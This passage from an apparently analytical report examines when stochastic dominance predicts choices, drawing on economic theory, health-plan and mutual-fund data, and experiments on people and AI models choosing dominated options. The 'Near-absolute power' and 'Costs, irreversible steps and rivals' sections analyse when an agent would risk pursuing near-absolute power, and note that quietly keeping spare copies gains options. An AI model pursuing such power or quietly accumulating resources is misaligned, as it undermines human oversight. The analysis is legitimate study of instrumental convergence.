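| 6 | 0.86% | 0.78% | All-or-nothing ranks higher |
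| 7 | 0.27% | 0.39% | Unranked |
| 8 | 0.27% | 0.20% | All-or-nothing ranks higher |
| 9 | 0.089% | 0.098% | Unranked |
| 10 | 0.089% | 0.049% | All-or-nothing ranks higher |

The all-or-nothing test always ranks higher once there are ten or more readings. With fewer, it ranks higher for some numbers of readings but not others, because an even-numbered reading doesn't improve a majority vote. For these two tests, the error rate determines the whole Blackwell order. To imitate the steady test, an agent using the all-or-nothing test must replace each all-blank result with an invented one that is equally likely whether the machine is faulty or sound. It can do so only if all-blank results are no more common than the overlap between the steady test's results for faulty and sound machines. The all-or-nothing test's error rate is half the frequency of all-blank results, and the steady test's is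 half the overlap.

Most pairs don't allow such a simple check, and Rényi divergences take its place. Suppose reading i has probability p_i in the true state and q_i in the other state. For each positive number t other than 1, the divergence is

D_t = 1/(t − 1) × log of the sum over i of p_i^t × q_i^(1−t).

At t = 1, the divergence is the average of log(p_i/q_i). Larger values of t give more weight to readings that strongly favor the truth. When t is below 1, a smaller sum means a larger divergence. The sum is then 1/2 for the all-or-nothing test and at least 0.6 for the steady test, so the all-or-nothing test has the larger divergence. It also has the larger divergence for every t from 1 upward, where its divergence is infinite.

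According to Mu and colleagues, one signal ranks above another after enough readings if it is higher on every divergence. This condition is necessary because each divergence reflects the payoff from some decision, so a signal that is better for every decision has higher divergences. Taking n independent readings multiplies every divergence by n, so repetition can't change which signal is higher.

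The proof that it is also sufficient for nearly all pairs has three main steps.

1. Each reading multiplies the odds of the true state by p_i/q_i. The logarithms of these factors add up over readings, so the evidence from n readings is a sum of n independent amounts.
2. One signal ranks above another exactly when its total evidence first-order dominates the other's, after subtracting from each an independent random amount with an exponential distribution. This turns a comparison over all decisions into a comparison of two lotteries.
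3. The chance that a sum of many independent amounts ends up far from its average shrinks exponentially, at a rate that the divergences determine. When one signal is ahead on every divergence, these rates give it the advantage at extreme levels of evidence. Near the averages, the law of large numbers is enough.

The theorem doesn't imply that repetition ranks most pairs of signals. Repetition ranks a pair only if one signal is ahead at every t for both states, and Mu and colleagues don't estimate how often that happens. They describe one signal that is ahead of another at every t when the first state is true but falls behind for t above 2 when the second state is true. They also acknowledge that their formula for a sufficient number of readings is far from tight.

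A weaker criterion ranks almost every pair. It lets the required number of readings vary with the decision and considers only decisions with finitely many possible actions. The economists Moscarini and Smith showed that, under this criterion, the better of two signals is the one for which the sum has the lower minimum over t between 0 and 1, provided the two minimums differ. The minimum is 0.5 for the all-or-nothing test and 0.6 for the steady one, so the all-or-nothing test is better. An observer who knows that an agent can take a great many readings can therefore usually predict which source it will prefer, although the number of readings needed may depend on what the agent wants to decide.

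*Matrix majorization in large samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar theorem for more than two states, using divergences that compare all the states at once. Its main result assumes that every reading is possible in every state. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) relaxes that assumption.

Adding a different source of information can sometimes replace repeating a measurement. For the same pairs of two-state signals, Mu and colleagues prove that there is an independent third source which, when combined with each signal, makes the first combination better than the second. This source is the informational counterpart of background noise. Both results require independence. An agent that reads the same log file ten times has only one reading, and ten files with a common error may be little more informative than one.

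### Exchange

Suppose an agent can have 100 dollars today or 121 dollars next year. Without a way to borrow or lend, neither option is better for every goal, because an impatient agent takes the 100 and a patient one takes the 121. If anyone can borrow and lend at 10% interest, both agents take the 121. The impatient agent borrows 110 today and uses the 121 to repay the loan next year. The patient agent waits for the 121, because taking the 100 and lending it would give it only 110 next year.

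The economist Irving Fisher developed this argument in the early twentieth century, and economists call the result Fisher's separation theorem. With perfect borrowing and lending, every owner of a business prefers the plan with the highest present value, whatever the owner's own taste for spending now or later. The theorem is an instance of menu inclusion. With x dollars today and y dollars next year, the agent can afford any spending plan for which

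x + y/1.1

is no more than the present value of what it has. The 121 dollars have a present value of 110, so they make affordable every plan that the 100 dollars do, and more.

In practice, borrowers pay higher interest rates than savers earn. Waiting for the 121 dollars earns a return of 21%, so the 121 ranks higher if the agent can borrow at less than 21%, and the 100 ranks higher if it can lend at more than 21%. If the agent can lend at 10% but has to pay 25% to borrow, it can raise only 96.80 today against the 121, and the choice is unranked again. An observer who doesn't know how patient the agent is can't predict choices whose return lies between the two rates. If the agent can't borrow at all, no return is high enough to make the later payment rank higher.

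Markets in goods have the same effect. If options bundle ten independent attributes, dominance ranks only about 0.2% of random pairs. If the agent could buy and sell all ten at fixed prices, the bundle with the higher market value would rank higher in every pair except ties. But few attributes trade that easily. An agent can sell surplus computing time, but it can't sell a machine's reliability separately from the machine. Selling a large amount may also push the price down, and an owner may care about what a business does as well as what it earns. An AI agent without a bank account or the legal power to sign contracts can't use most markets.

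### Long horizons

Suppose an agent starts with one machine and has ten steps. At each step, every machine can build two more machines, make ten paperclips or make ten staples. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible should build machines for nine steps and make paperclips only at the tenth. It finishes with 196,830 paperclips, compared with 100 if it makes paperclips from the start. An agent that wants staples should do the same for the first nine steps. An observer who doesn't know which product the agent wants can therefore predict the first nine of the ten steps, or the first 99 if there are 100.

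Economists call results of this kind turnpike theorems. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow introduced the name in 1958, comparing the best path of a growing economy to a highway that drivers take for a long trip even if it's out of their way at both ends. Under standard assumptions about production, a plan that yields as much as possible of some final mix of goods stays close to the fastest-growing mix for all but a limited number of steps, and that limit doesn't depend on the length of the plan.

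Agents with different goals all build machines first only if their goals concern the final outcome alone and are hard to satisfy. An agent that wants ten paperclips in total can make them at once, so it has no reason to build machines first. An agent that needs some paperclips at every step has to divert machines to making them throughout. The risk of losing all the machines also matters. If paperclips count as soon as the agent makes them, and a rival destroys all the machines with a probability above two thirds at each step, the agent does best never to build any.

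A further limit of turnpike theorems for investors is that agents with different goals may invest similarly only when the end is far off. Suppose two agents each have 100 dollars to divide between a safe account at 5% interest and a risky asset. The first values final wealth w at log w and always puts 20% of its wealth in the risky asset. The second values it at log(w + 100), so it invests as the first would if the first were due an extra 100 dollars at the end. With one year to go, that extra sum is worth about 95 dollars today, and the second agent puts 39 dollars in the risky asset. With fifty years to go, the sum is worth less than 9 dollars today, and the second agent puts in about 22 dollars, close to the first agent's 20.

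The two converge because they have similar attitudes to risk when rich. An agent with utility −1/w is more cautious at every level of wealth. On a repeated even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the agent with log utility stakes 20% of its wealth each round and the cautious one about 10%, however many rounds remain. Over enough rounds, the agent staking 20% almost certainly finishes richer, but its strategy doesn't dominate, because a bad enough run of losses would leave it poorer than the cautious agent. A long horizon therefore makes agents behave alike if they differ only in what they want to buy or how they feel about small sums, but not if they differ in how much risk they accept when rich.

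### Near-absolute power

In the later paper on power, Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so its menu of options includes every other menu, and no agent could do better with a different one.

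Nobody has absolute power, but a menu that comes close to it is almost as good. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can give any one of them a 98% chance and the others 1% each. By randomizing, it can produce any lottery that gives each outcome at least a 1% chance, which covers about 94% of the triangle of possible lotteries. This menu still doesn't include a rival menu that guarantees one outcome, and an agent that wants only that outcome would prefer the rival.

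The ordering is less useful for predicting how much an agent would risk for such power. Suppose the agent's worst outcome is worth 0 to it, its best outcome 1, and the power 0.99, and that a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome. If the agent's present prospects are worth 0.30, it should accept up to a 70% chance of failure. If they are worth 0.95, it should accept only about 4%, and if they are worth more than 0.99, it shouldn't try at all. The value of those prospects depends on the goal, so to predict how much risk the agent would take, an observer has to know at least whether it is easy to please.

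Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rivals, much like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals can't get anything like absolute power. Trying to gain power there is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. If nine attempts in ten fail, only agents whose present prospects are worth less than about 0.10 should try, even if success would be worth 0.99. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world.

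### Costs, irreversible steps and rivals

Even a tiny cost can break inclusion. If a voucher for Lyon or Marseille costs one euro and a voucher for Lyon alone is free, the first no longer includes the second, because an agent that buys it reaches Lyon with one euro less. An agent that wants to go to Lyon should therefore take the free voucher. A market can restore the ranking. If the agent could sell the right to go to Marseille for two euros, the more expensive voucher would again offer everything the free one does.

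Irreversible steps can create an ordering that holds for every goal, or prevent one. Suppose a software agent can delete a file or keep it. If storage is free and nobody reads the file in the meantime, keeping it is at least as good for every goal, because the agent can still delete it later. This ordering depends on deletion being irreversible. If the agent could restore the file without any loss, both choices would leave it with the same options, and the ordering would predict nothing. But when both choices are irreversible, as when an agent has to overwrite one of two files, each rules out something the other allows, so neither is at least as good for every goal.

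Other agents' reactions are harder to deal with, because a larger set of actions may no longer mean a larger set of results. Suppose a company earns 10 if it has a market to itself, 4 if it shares the market with a newcomer and 1 if it fights a price war. If the company is free to share or fight, the newcomer expects it to share and enters, so the company earns 4. If the company has signed contracts that force it to fight any newcomer, the newcomer stays out and the company earns 10, even though it has fewer actions available. Menu inclusion compares lotteries over final results, so an observer who compared lists of actions instead would predict the wrong choice.

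Agents don't always have a reason to resist another agent's power. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can have the power to get a result only if the others lack the power to prevent it, so the others have a reason to resist.

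Other actors can respond only to what they notice or expect. An agent that quietly keeps a spare copy of a file probably provokes nobody, and it gains options. An agent that buys up a large share of the world's computing power can expect competitors and governments to respond, and what it can then achieve depends on what they do.

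## Field data on how often real choices contain a dominated option

Employers, fund companies and shops decide which options people choose from, so a real menu can contain many more dominated options than a random one, or none. This is convenient to measure in American employer health insurance, because a health plan is mostly a rule that turns a year's medical bills into a cost for the employee. Anyone who knows two plans' rules can work out whether one is cheaper whatever the bills turn out to be.

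### When one health plan dominates another

An employee pays a premium whether or not they fall ill. They also pay all their medical bills up to an amount called the deductible, then a share of any further bills until their own spending on bills reaches a yearly cap. The insurer pays the rest. A high-deductible plan usually has a lower premium, and many employers put money into a health savings account for employees who choose such a plan.

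Suppose plan L has a premium of 1,800 dollars, a deductible of 500 and a cap of 3,000. Plan H has a premium of 1,200, a deductible of 1,800 and a cap of 3,700. Under both plans, the employee pays 20% of bills between the deductible and the cap. These differences are close to the averages Liu and Sydnor (2020) report in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*. They also found that employers contribute an average of about 500 dollars for employees in the high-deductible plan.

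Bills up to 500 dollars cost the employee the same under either plan. Between 500 and 1,800 dollars, the employee pays all of each additional dollar under H but 20 cents under L, so the extra cost of H grows to 0.8 × 1,300 = 1,040 dollars. The difference stays at that level until bills total 11,300 dollars, when H reaches its cap, and then shrinks to 700 dollars as L approaches its cap. The employee saves 600 dollars in premiums by choosing H, plus whatever the employer contributes.

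| Medical bills for the year | Extra spending on bills under H | Net saving from H, employer adds 500 | Net saving from H, employer adds 400 | Net saving from H, employer adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 500 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1,800 | 1,040 | 60 | −40 | −440 |
| 11,300 | 1,040 | 60 | −40 | −440 |
| 13,000 or more | 700 | 400 | 300 | −100 |

Costs follow straight lines between these bill levels, so a plan that is cheaper in all five rows is cheaper at every level. H is always cheaper with a contribution of 500 dollars. With no contribution, choosing H is a tradeoff, because it costs less in healthy years and more in bad ones.

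Being cheaper at every level of bills is equivalent to first-order dominance here, because neither plan's cost falls as bills rise. The most expensive years under one plan are therefore also the most expensive under the other, so comparing the two cost distributions is the same as comparing the plans bill by bill.

With a contribution of 400 dollars, H costs up to 40 dollars more than L when bills are between 1,750 and 11,500 dollars, so an employee who is sure their bills will fall in that range should take L. H can still have second-order dominance. The test adds up H's savings, weighted by probability, from the most expensive years down to the cheapest. If the running total never falls below zero, everyone who dislikes risk does at least as well with H. For example, if 8% of years bring bills above 13,000 dollars and 50% bring bills in the range where H costs more, H gains at least 24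 dollars on average from the most expensive years and loses at most 20 dollars on average in that range, so it passes the test.

Real plans have many more rules than this, such as fixed fees for doctor visits. Liu and Sydnor replaced these rules with a single percentage that leaves the insurer covering the same share of bills for a typical population. One plan with a 20% share for most services, 25% for most prescriptions and a 20-dollar fee for seeing a doctor became a plan with a single share of 21%. The method assumes a typical mix of services at each level of bills. The comparison also assumes that a firm's high-deductible plan gives at least as good access to doctors as the other plan. The survey had no data on access, but earlier studies suggest that this assumption usually holds.

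### How many employers offer a dominated plan

Liu and Sydnor applied this test to 331 employers that offered one high-deductible and one lower-deductible plan in 2015. The high-deductible plan was cheaper at every level of medical bills for 37% of these employers, and the lower-deductible plan was always cheaper for another 2%. First-order dominance therefore covered about 39% of these two-plan menus. Where the high-deductible plan dominated, a representative employee would have saved an average of $1,121 a year by choosing it.

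At a further 25% of employers, the high-deductible plan cost less in both the best and the worst case but more somewhere in between. At 84% of these employers, the plan still had second-order dominance, meaning it was the better choice for everyone who dislikes risk. Liu and Sydnor put the total share of employers where the high-deductible plan dominates in this sense at 53%, but their separate figures (37% plus 84% of the 25%) add up to 58%, so the phrase in their summary, "roughly half", is safer. The share stayed near half when they repeated the calculation separately for people with low and high expected medical spending.

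These figures apply to firms that offered exactly this pair of plans, which were only 417 of the 1,761 firms that reported offering health insurance. Many American employers offer just one type of plan.

Coverage also depends heavily on which benefits and drawbacks the observer includes. A savings account's tax advantages make the high-deductible plan more valuable, but the account can be a nuisance to use, and some employees may not realize that the employer's contribution is theirs.

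| Assumption about the employee | Share of employers whose high-deductible plan is always cheaper |
|---|---|
| Counts the employer's contribution in full and has no hassle | 37% |
| Also pays the legal maximum into the savings account | 60% |
| Invests that money for 30 years at 8% interest | 77% |
| Has 78 dollars of hassle a year | 31% |
| Has 1,110 dollars of hassle a year | 4% |
| Ignores the employer's contribution (284 employers with savings accounts, where the baseline is 36%) | 12% |

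The two hassle figures come from earlier estimates of the value consumers seem to place on these plans, inferred from their behavior. The figures could reflect hours of paperwork or a mistaken fear of it, and which one it is affects how a prediction should be scored. An employee who avoids real paperwork is choosing between unranked plans, while one who avoids imagined paperwork has taken the worse of two ranked plans. The last row is clearer because an employee who overlooks 500 dollars still gets less money than they could have.

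### Many employees take the dominated plan

At the employers whose high-deductible plan was always cheaper, an average of 47% of employees were enrolled in it. With this 47% compliance, coverage of 37%, and the 50% expected from coin tossing, the score from the start of the report is 0.37 × (0.47 − 0.50), or about −0.01. Using dominance to predict these employees' plans would therefore have been slightly less accurate than tossing a coin every time.

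Employees gave some weight to the finances. Only 25% were in the high-deductible plan where the two plans presented a real tradeoff, compared with 47% where that plan dominated. Even then, most employees chose the lower deductible. An observer who ignored dominance and always predicted the lower-deductible plan would have been right 75% of the time at the first group of employers and 53% at the second.

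Studies that follow individual employees have found similar results. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) used 2014 to 2017 records from a large public university. One of the university's three plans stochastically dominated the other two for almost all employees, so coverage was close to 100%, yet most employees chose a dominated plan. Liu and Sydnor describe two earlier studies of single firms, one by Handel and one by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, in which employees also routinely chose dominated plans. People with chronic illnesses, lower incomes or less education were more likely to take the costly low-deductible plans.

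Unusual goals are a hard way to explain these choices. An employee would have to want to pay more for the same medical care, or care about something the plan comparison leaves out. Confusion is a simpler explanation, since working out the costs means combining a premium, a deductible, a coinsurance rate, an out-of-pocket cap and a contribution. Some enrollees may also have chosen their plan when its price was different and never reviewed their options again.

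### Why dominated plans stay on the menu

Dominated plans are surprisingly common, given that employers can see every plan they offer and often pay consultants to help design the menu. Liu and Sydnor found them at similar rates across firm sizes, industries, salary levels and degrees of unionization.

This happens largely because employers price each plan according to who joins it. Healthier employees tend to choose high deductibles, so those plans cost less than their thinner coverage alone would explain. At firms where the deductibles differed by about 1,000 dollars, the difference in coverage was worth 407 dollars a year to a representative employee, but total premiums differed by 952 dollars. Employers contributed about the same amount to each plan on average, so employees who chose the high deductible received the rest of the difference through lower premiums.

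The high-deductible plan therefore dominates partly because some people don't choose it. If everyone moved to it and used as much medical care as before, its average cost would rise, and employers would probably make it less generous, so it might no longer dominate. Among firms that offer only one type of plan, premiums differ by about as much as the insurance coverage does. An observer who measures how much of a menu like this the ordering covers can't assume that the figure would stay the same if people chose better.

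Some employers also deliberately favor the high-deductible plan by contributing more to it. When Liu and Sydnor recalculated the menus without these extra contributions, 45% of the cases of strict dominance disappeared, which would reduce the share of employers with such a case from 37% to about 20%. There is little evidence that these employers are trying to move their staff to the cheaper high-deductible plan before dropping the other one. Among firms observed in consecutive years, only about 8% dropped the lower-deductible plan, and firms were no more likely to drop it when the high-deductible plan had the lower worst-case cost.

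Regulation can prevent this kind of dominance. On the public insurance exchanges set up by the Affordable Care Act, an insurer must price all its plans as if the same average population would join each one, so premiums differ only because coverage does. Employers don't have to follow this rule. Offering more choices doesn't solve the problem. Liu and Sydnor cite a study by Abaluck and Gruber in which school districts that expanded their menus typically added plans that were poor value.

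### Funds that the market index dominates

First-order dominance ranked options in 39% of the health-plan menus, but it ranked none of 871 American mutual funds against the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, compared each fund's monthly returns with the index's from January 2014 to January 2024. All the funds were value funds, which buy shares their managers consider underpriced.

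When a fund's 120 monthly returns and the index's are each sorted from worst to best, one first-order dominates the other only if its return is at least as high at every position. A fund that moves more sharply than the market usually does worse in bad months and better in good ones, so neither dominates. Even if every fund's returns had been drawn independently from the index's distribution, about 14 of the 871 comparisons would have shown dominance by chance, on average.

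Second-order dominance ranked the two options in 60% of the comparisons. The index dominated 507 funds, and 19 funds dominated the index. This is mostly because the index had a higher average return than 705 of the funds, and an option with a lower average return can never second-order dominate one with a higher average.

Mao and colleagues also tested classes of goals between these two. One class includes investors who like risk, as long as an extra dollar is worth at most twice as much to them when they are richer as when they are poorer. Another sets a fixed limit on how fast the value of extra return can rise. If one month's return is 20 percentage points higher than another's, a little extra return can be worth at most 22% more in the better month. In an experiment that Mao and colleagues cite, more than 96% of subjects stayed within this second limit.

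| Investors in the class | Comparisons ranked | Ranked after adding background noise |
|---|---|---|
| All who want higher returns | 0% | 0% |
| Extra money never worth more than twice as much when richer | 18% | 31% |
| Limited rise in the value of extra return | 52% | 54% |
| All who dislike risk or are neutral to it | 60% | 64% |

Almost all of the gain in coverage therefore comes from excluding investors with a strong taste for risk. An observer can rank the options in about half of these comparisons without assuming that the investor dislikes risk.

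The background noise added 0, 10 or 20 percentage points to each month's return, with equal probability, whether the investor held the fund or the index. It had the largest effect on the class that allows a fairly strong taste for risk, but it produced no first-order rankings. As in the coin-toss example, bounded noise can't make up for a lower worst-case result.

These percentages describe the past decade, and an investor choosing a fund in 2014 couldn't have known them. The sample also includes only funds that lasted the whole ten years. If the funds that closed did worse than the survivors, a 2014 menu would have contained more funds that the index went on to dominate. Rankings can also change between periods. *Stochastic Dominance Analysis of iShares* (Gasbarro, Wong and Zumwalt, 2007) found such changes among 18 funds that track national stock markets.

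Comparing funds only with the index also misses some pairs of funds that first-order dominance would rank. If two funds hold the same shares and one charges lower fees, the cheaper fund returns more every month. Mao and colleagues didn't compare funds with each other, so we can't tell from their data how common such pairs are.

In *Mean-variance versus stochastic dominance*, Pinto and Acuña (2013) tested every pair of 47 Chilean funds for third-order dominance, which requires agreement only among investors who dislike risk and mind it most when returns are low. Only three funds came out undominated, which would mean that 94% were dominated. But the true share must be lower, because their test doesn't compare average returns. It counts a fund that lost a little money on average as dominating one that gained 1.44% a month. The class of investors also includes those who care only about the average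 return, and they would prefer the second fund, so the first can't dominate it.

There is less evidence on whether investors choose the higher-ranked funds than on whether people choose the higher-ranked health plans. Jiang, Wen and colleagues, in *Mutual fund stochastic dominance*, found that investors on average don't respond rationally to whether a fund second-order dominates the market. Managers who own more of their own fund tend to produce returns that dominate the market's. If investors don't move their money in response, competition for that money is a weak reason to expect dominated funds to disappear.

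### Coverage on an AI agent's menus

The coverage of first-order dominance ranges from zero for the value funds to nearly 100% at the university, so no typical human figure can stand in for an AI agent's. Dominated plans appear when someone prices options separately and then puts them on the same menu. An agent that rents computing power could face such a menu if a provider introduced a faster, cheaper machine but left the old one on its price list. An agent choosing between a fast, expensive machine and a slow, cheap one faces a real tradeoff, as an employee does when neither plan dominates the other.

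Measuring coverage in an agent's task logs also raises a problem that the health-plan studies avoid. An employer offers a fixed list of plans, but an agent that writes its own commands has no such list, and its log may record only the command it ran. The researcher therefore has to decide which alternatives to count. For every command, they could add an option that does the same thing after a pointless ten-second wait, and every step would then contain a dominated option. Counting only the alternatives that the agent seriously considered might leave almost no dominated options. Measured coverage would depend more on the researcher's choice of alternatives than on the agent's environment.

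A more informative count would use menus set by someone other than the agent or the researcher, such as a list of available tools, models or machines with their prices. The researcher would also have to look for drawbacks that the log doesn't record. For example, a slower search tool may look dominated if the log doesn't show that the faster one often stops to ask a person for permission. Including such drawbacks could reduce coverage as sharply as including hassle does for health plans, where the share can fall from 37% to 4%. To check whether the permission step explains the agent's choice, the researcher could remove it and see whether the agent switches tools.

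How often the employees chose dominated health plans is a poor guide to how often an AI agent would choose dominated options. A current AI model can easily do the arithmetic in the health-plan example, so it is less likely to fail because the calculation is hard. But it still has to recognize that the comparison is worth making. An agent that keeps using the first tool that worked could miss a better one, just as an employee who never looks at the plan options again could miss a better plan.

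## Experiments offering people and AI models a dominated option

An employee who takes a dominated health plan may have a reason that isn't in the records. Experimenters can remove most such reasons by writing options that differ only in a few stated numbers. Even then, most people take the worse option if its numbers are presented misleadingly. AI models make similar mistakes, though newer ones seem to make them less often.

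### Getting most people to choose the worse lottery

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum published a recipe for this in 1997. Start with a lottery of 20 tickets, of which two pay 12 pounds and eighteen pay 96. To make a better lottery, raise one of the 12-pound tickets to 14. To make a worse one, cut one of the 96-pound tickets to 90. Then describe the two results by their different prizes:

- Better lottery: a 5% chance of 12 pounds, a 5% chance of 14 and a 90% chance of 96.
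- Worse lottery: a 10% chance of 12 pounds, a 5% chance of 90 and an 85% chance of 96.

In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) offered people this choice, and 68% took the worse lottery. Compliance was 32%, so an observer would have done better by predicting the dominated option.

Another group saw the same lotteries with the tickets matched up.

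| Tickets | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 |
| 1 | 96 | 90 |
| 17 | 96 | 96 |

In this form, only 18% took the worse lottery. Tversky and Kahneman reported a similar contrast in 1986. Most of their subjects took a dominated gamble, but nobody did when the format let them compare the two gambles line by line.

Birnbaum's explanation is that people give each line of a description some weight beyond its probability. In the extreme case, someone who ignored the probabilities and averaged the listed prizes would value the better lottery at about 41 pounds and the worse one at 66, because the worse one has two lines with high prizes. In the matched form, the averages would be 54.50 for the better lottery and 52.50 for the worse one, so the same person would switch to the better lottery. Real subjects do pay attention to probabilities, but splitting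 a high prize into two lines still makes a lottery more attractive to them.

*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) presents a formal theory in which people must respect dominance when both lotteries divide their probability into matching branches, but may choose the dominated option when the branches don't match.

The mistake often persists after training. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues had participants switch back and forth at least six times between the two forms of the choice, comparing the lotteries ticket by ticket. When participants chose again, 24% moved from the worse lottery to the better one, but 13% moved the other way. In a second experiment, 59% of trained participants still took the worse lottery, compared with 66% of those who had only waited 20 seconds.

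Carelessness explains only a small part of these choices. From repeated answers to the same question, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues estimated that about 72% of untrained participants really preferred the worse lottery, and that people answered against their own preference about 14% of the time. Allowing participants to say they were indifferent also had little effect, since only 17 of 401 did so before training.

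However, the better lottery pays 87.70 pounds on average and the worse one 87.30, so the mistake costs less than half a percent of the average payoff. Birnbaum's recipe shows that people can miss dominance when it is hidden and the loss is small, but not how often they meet such choices.

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) give some evidence about a broader set of lotteries in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*. They trained a neural network on Choices13K, a public dataset of people's decisions on nearly 10,000 lottery menus. A second algorithm then searched for new menus on which the network predicted choices that no expected-utility maximizer would make. The search was not set up to look for dominance violations, but 753 of the 881 cases it found among lotteries with two payoffs were violations of first-order dominance, as were 1,634 of the 1,982 among lotteries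 with three payoffs.

These are shares of the cases that the search found, so they don't measure how often people make the mistake. The cases are also predictions, and Mullainathan and Rambachan tested other kinds of anomaly when they recruited new participants. A more useful figure comes from Choices13K itself, where violations occur on 14% of the menus. People can violate dominance only where it ranks the options, so its coverage in that dataset must be at least 14%.

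### Eight listings for the same product

The closest equivalent for AI models is an online shopping experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a mock store called ACES and asked AI agents to buy something for a user who had stated no particular requirements. The agent saw two rows of four listings. In one set of tests, the listings were identical except that one had a lower price or a higher rating. The researchers shuffled the positions, and an agent picking at random would miss the better listing 87.5% of the time.

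The table gives the share of trials in which each model missed it.

| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
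| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models generally picked the better listing more often when rating gaps were larger. When the eight ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the highest-rated listing 4.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 6.0% of the time, well below their failure rates when the best listing led by only 0.1 stars.

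Widely varying prices didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 in the same way. It never missed the cheapest listing when one listing was discounted by 10%, but it did 4.3% of the time when all eight prices were random, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean price. The gap between the two lowest random prices averages about 11% of the mean price, but they are sometimes almost equal. The agent also has to compare eight different numbers instead of spotting one that stands out.

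A product's position, though irrelevant to its value, can outweigh a small price advantage. In separate trials with eight different products, Allouah and colleagues estimated how much each model's choices depended on position. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of about 113%. The equivalent increase was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect. Position can't fully explain missed discounts, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 was the most affected by row of the three models and still almost always found the listing that was 1% cheaper.

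All seven models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the researchers ran them without extended reasoning, so these rates are a poor guide to how agents behave in late 2026. But they show that compliance can vary a great deal between models, and between a price and a rating for the same model.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of investment portfolios with stated average returns and standard deviations. In some pairs, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and all twelve models chose that portfolio every time. None of the models reasoned before answering.

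Like second-order dominance, this ranking assumes that the investor dislikes risk. The dominance was also easy to see, because the portfolios came from a grid with steps of one percentage point for returns and five for standard deviations. The better portfolio's return was therefore at least one point higher, and its standard deviation at least five points lower.

The scoring was lenient too. A model passed on a pair if it was more likely to choose the better portfolio than the worse one, after a correction for the order in which they appeared. A model that chose the better portfolio just 51% of the time on every pair would therefore get a perfect score. GPT-4o would pass the 0.1-star test by a similar standard, because it chose the better-rated listing 28% of the time and the other seven listings about 10% each on average. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a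 way to make this kind of test stricter, by requiring a model to agree with a fixed ranking of each pair in a minimum share of its answers.

A dominated option can affect a model's choice even if the model never takes it. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and checked whether this changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. The odds changed for every model. Gemma 4 had the lowest stability score, 0.12, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. The smaller Llama 3.1 model had the highest, 0.92, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. An observer who correctly rules out the dominated portfolio can therefore still misjudge which of the other two the model will take.

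Several experiments suggest that reasoning before answering makes models more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested compliance with four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, which requires that a model prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Models complied more often when they reasoned first.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models' choices between risky options with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, reasoning models' choices correlated with that agent's at 0.86 to 1, and conversational models' choices at below 0.5. Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first. An agent that maximizes expected payoff never chooses a first-order dominated option, so the high correlations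 are indirect evidence that reasoning models rarely choose one, though the study used only three basic pairs of options.

Models also did worse when they had to work out the odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, all the leading models moved away from maximizing expected payoff, though most of the reasoning models did so only moderately. An agent that learns about its options from logs or past attempts may therefore miss dominance that it would recognize in a table of probabilities.

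A preregistered experiment in May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of gambles that involved a tradeoff and eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, the experimenter asked three questions in separate sessions: which gamble the model preferred, what price it would put on the first, and what price it would put on the second. With three wordings, two reasoning settings, four models and ten repetitions, this came to 25,920 calls. The author describes the paper as unfinished.

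Each tradeoff pair had one gamble with a likely but small prize and one with an unlikely but large prize, such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32. A model is inconsistent if it chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other. With the main wording, models were inconsistent in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

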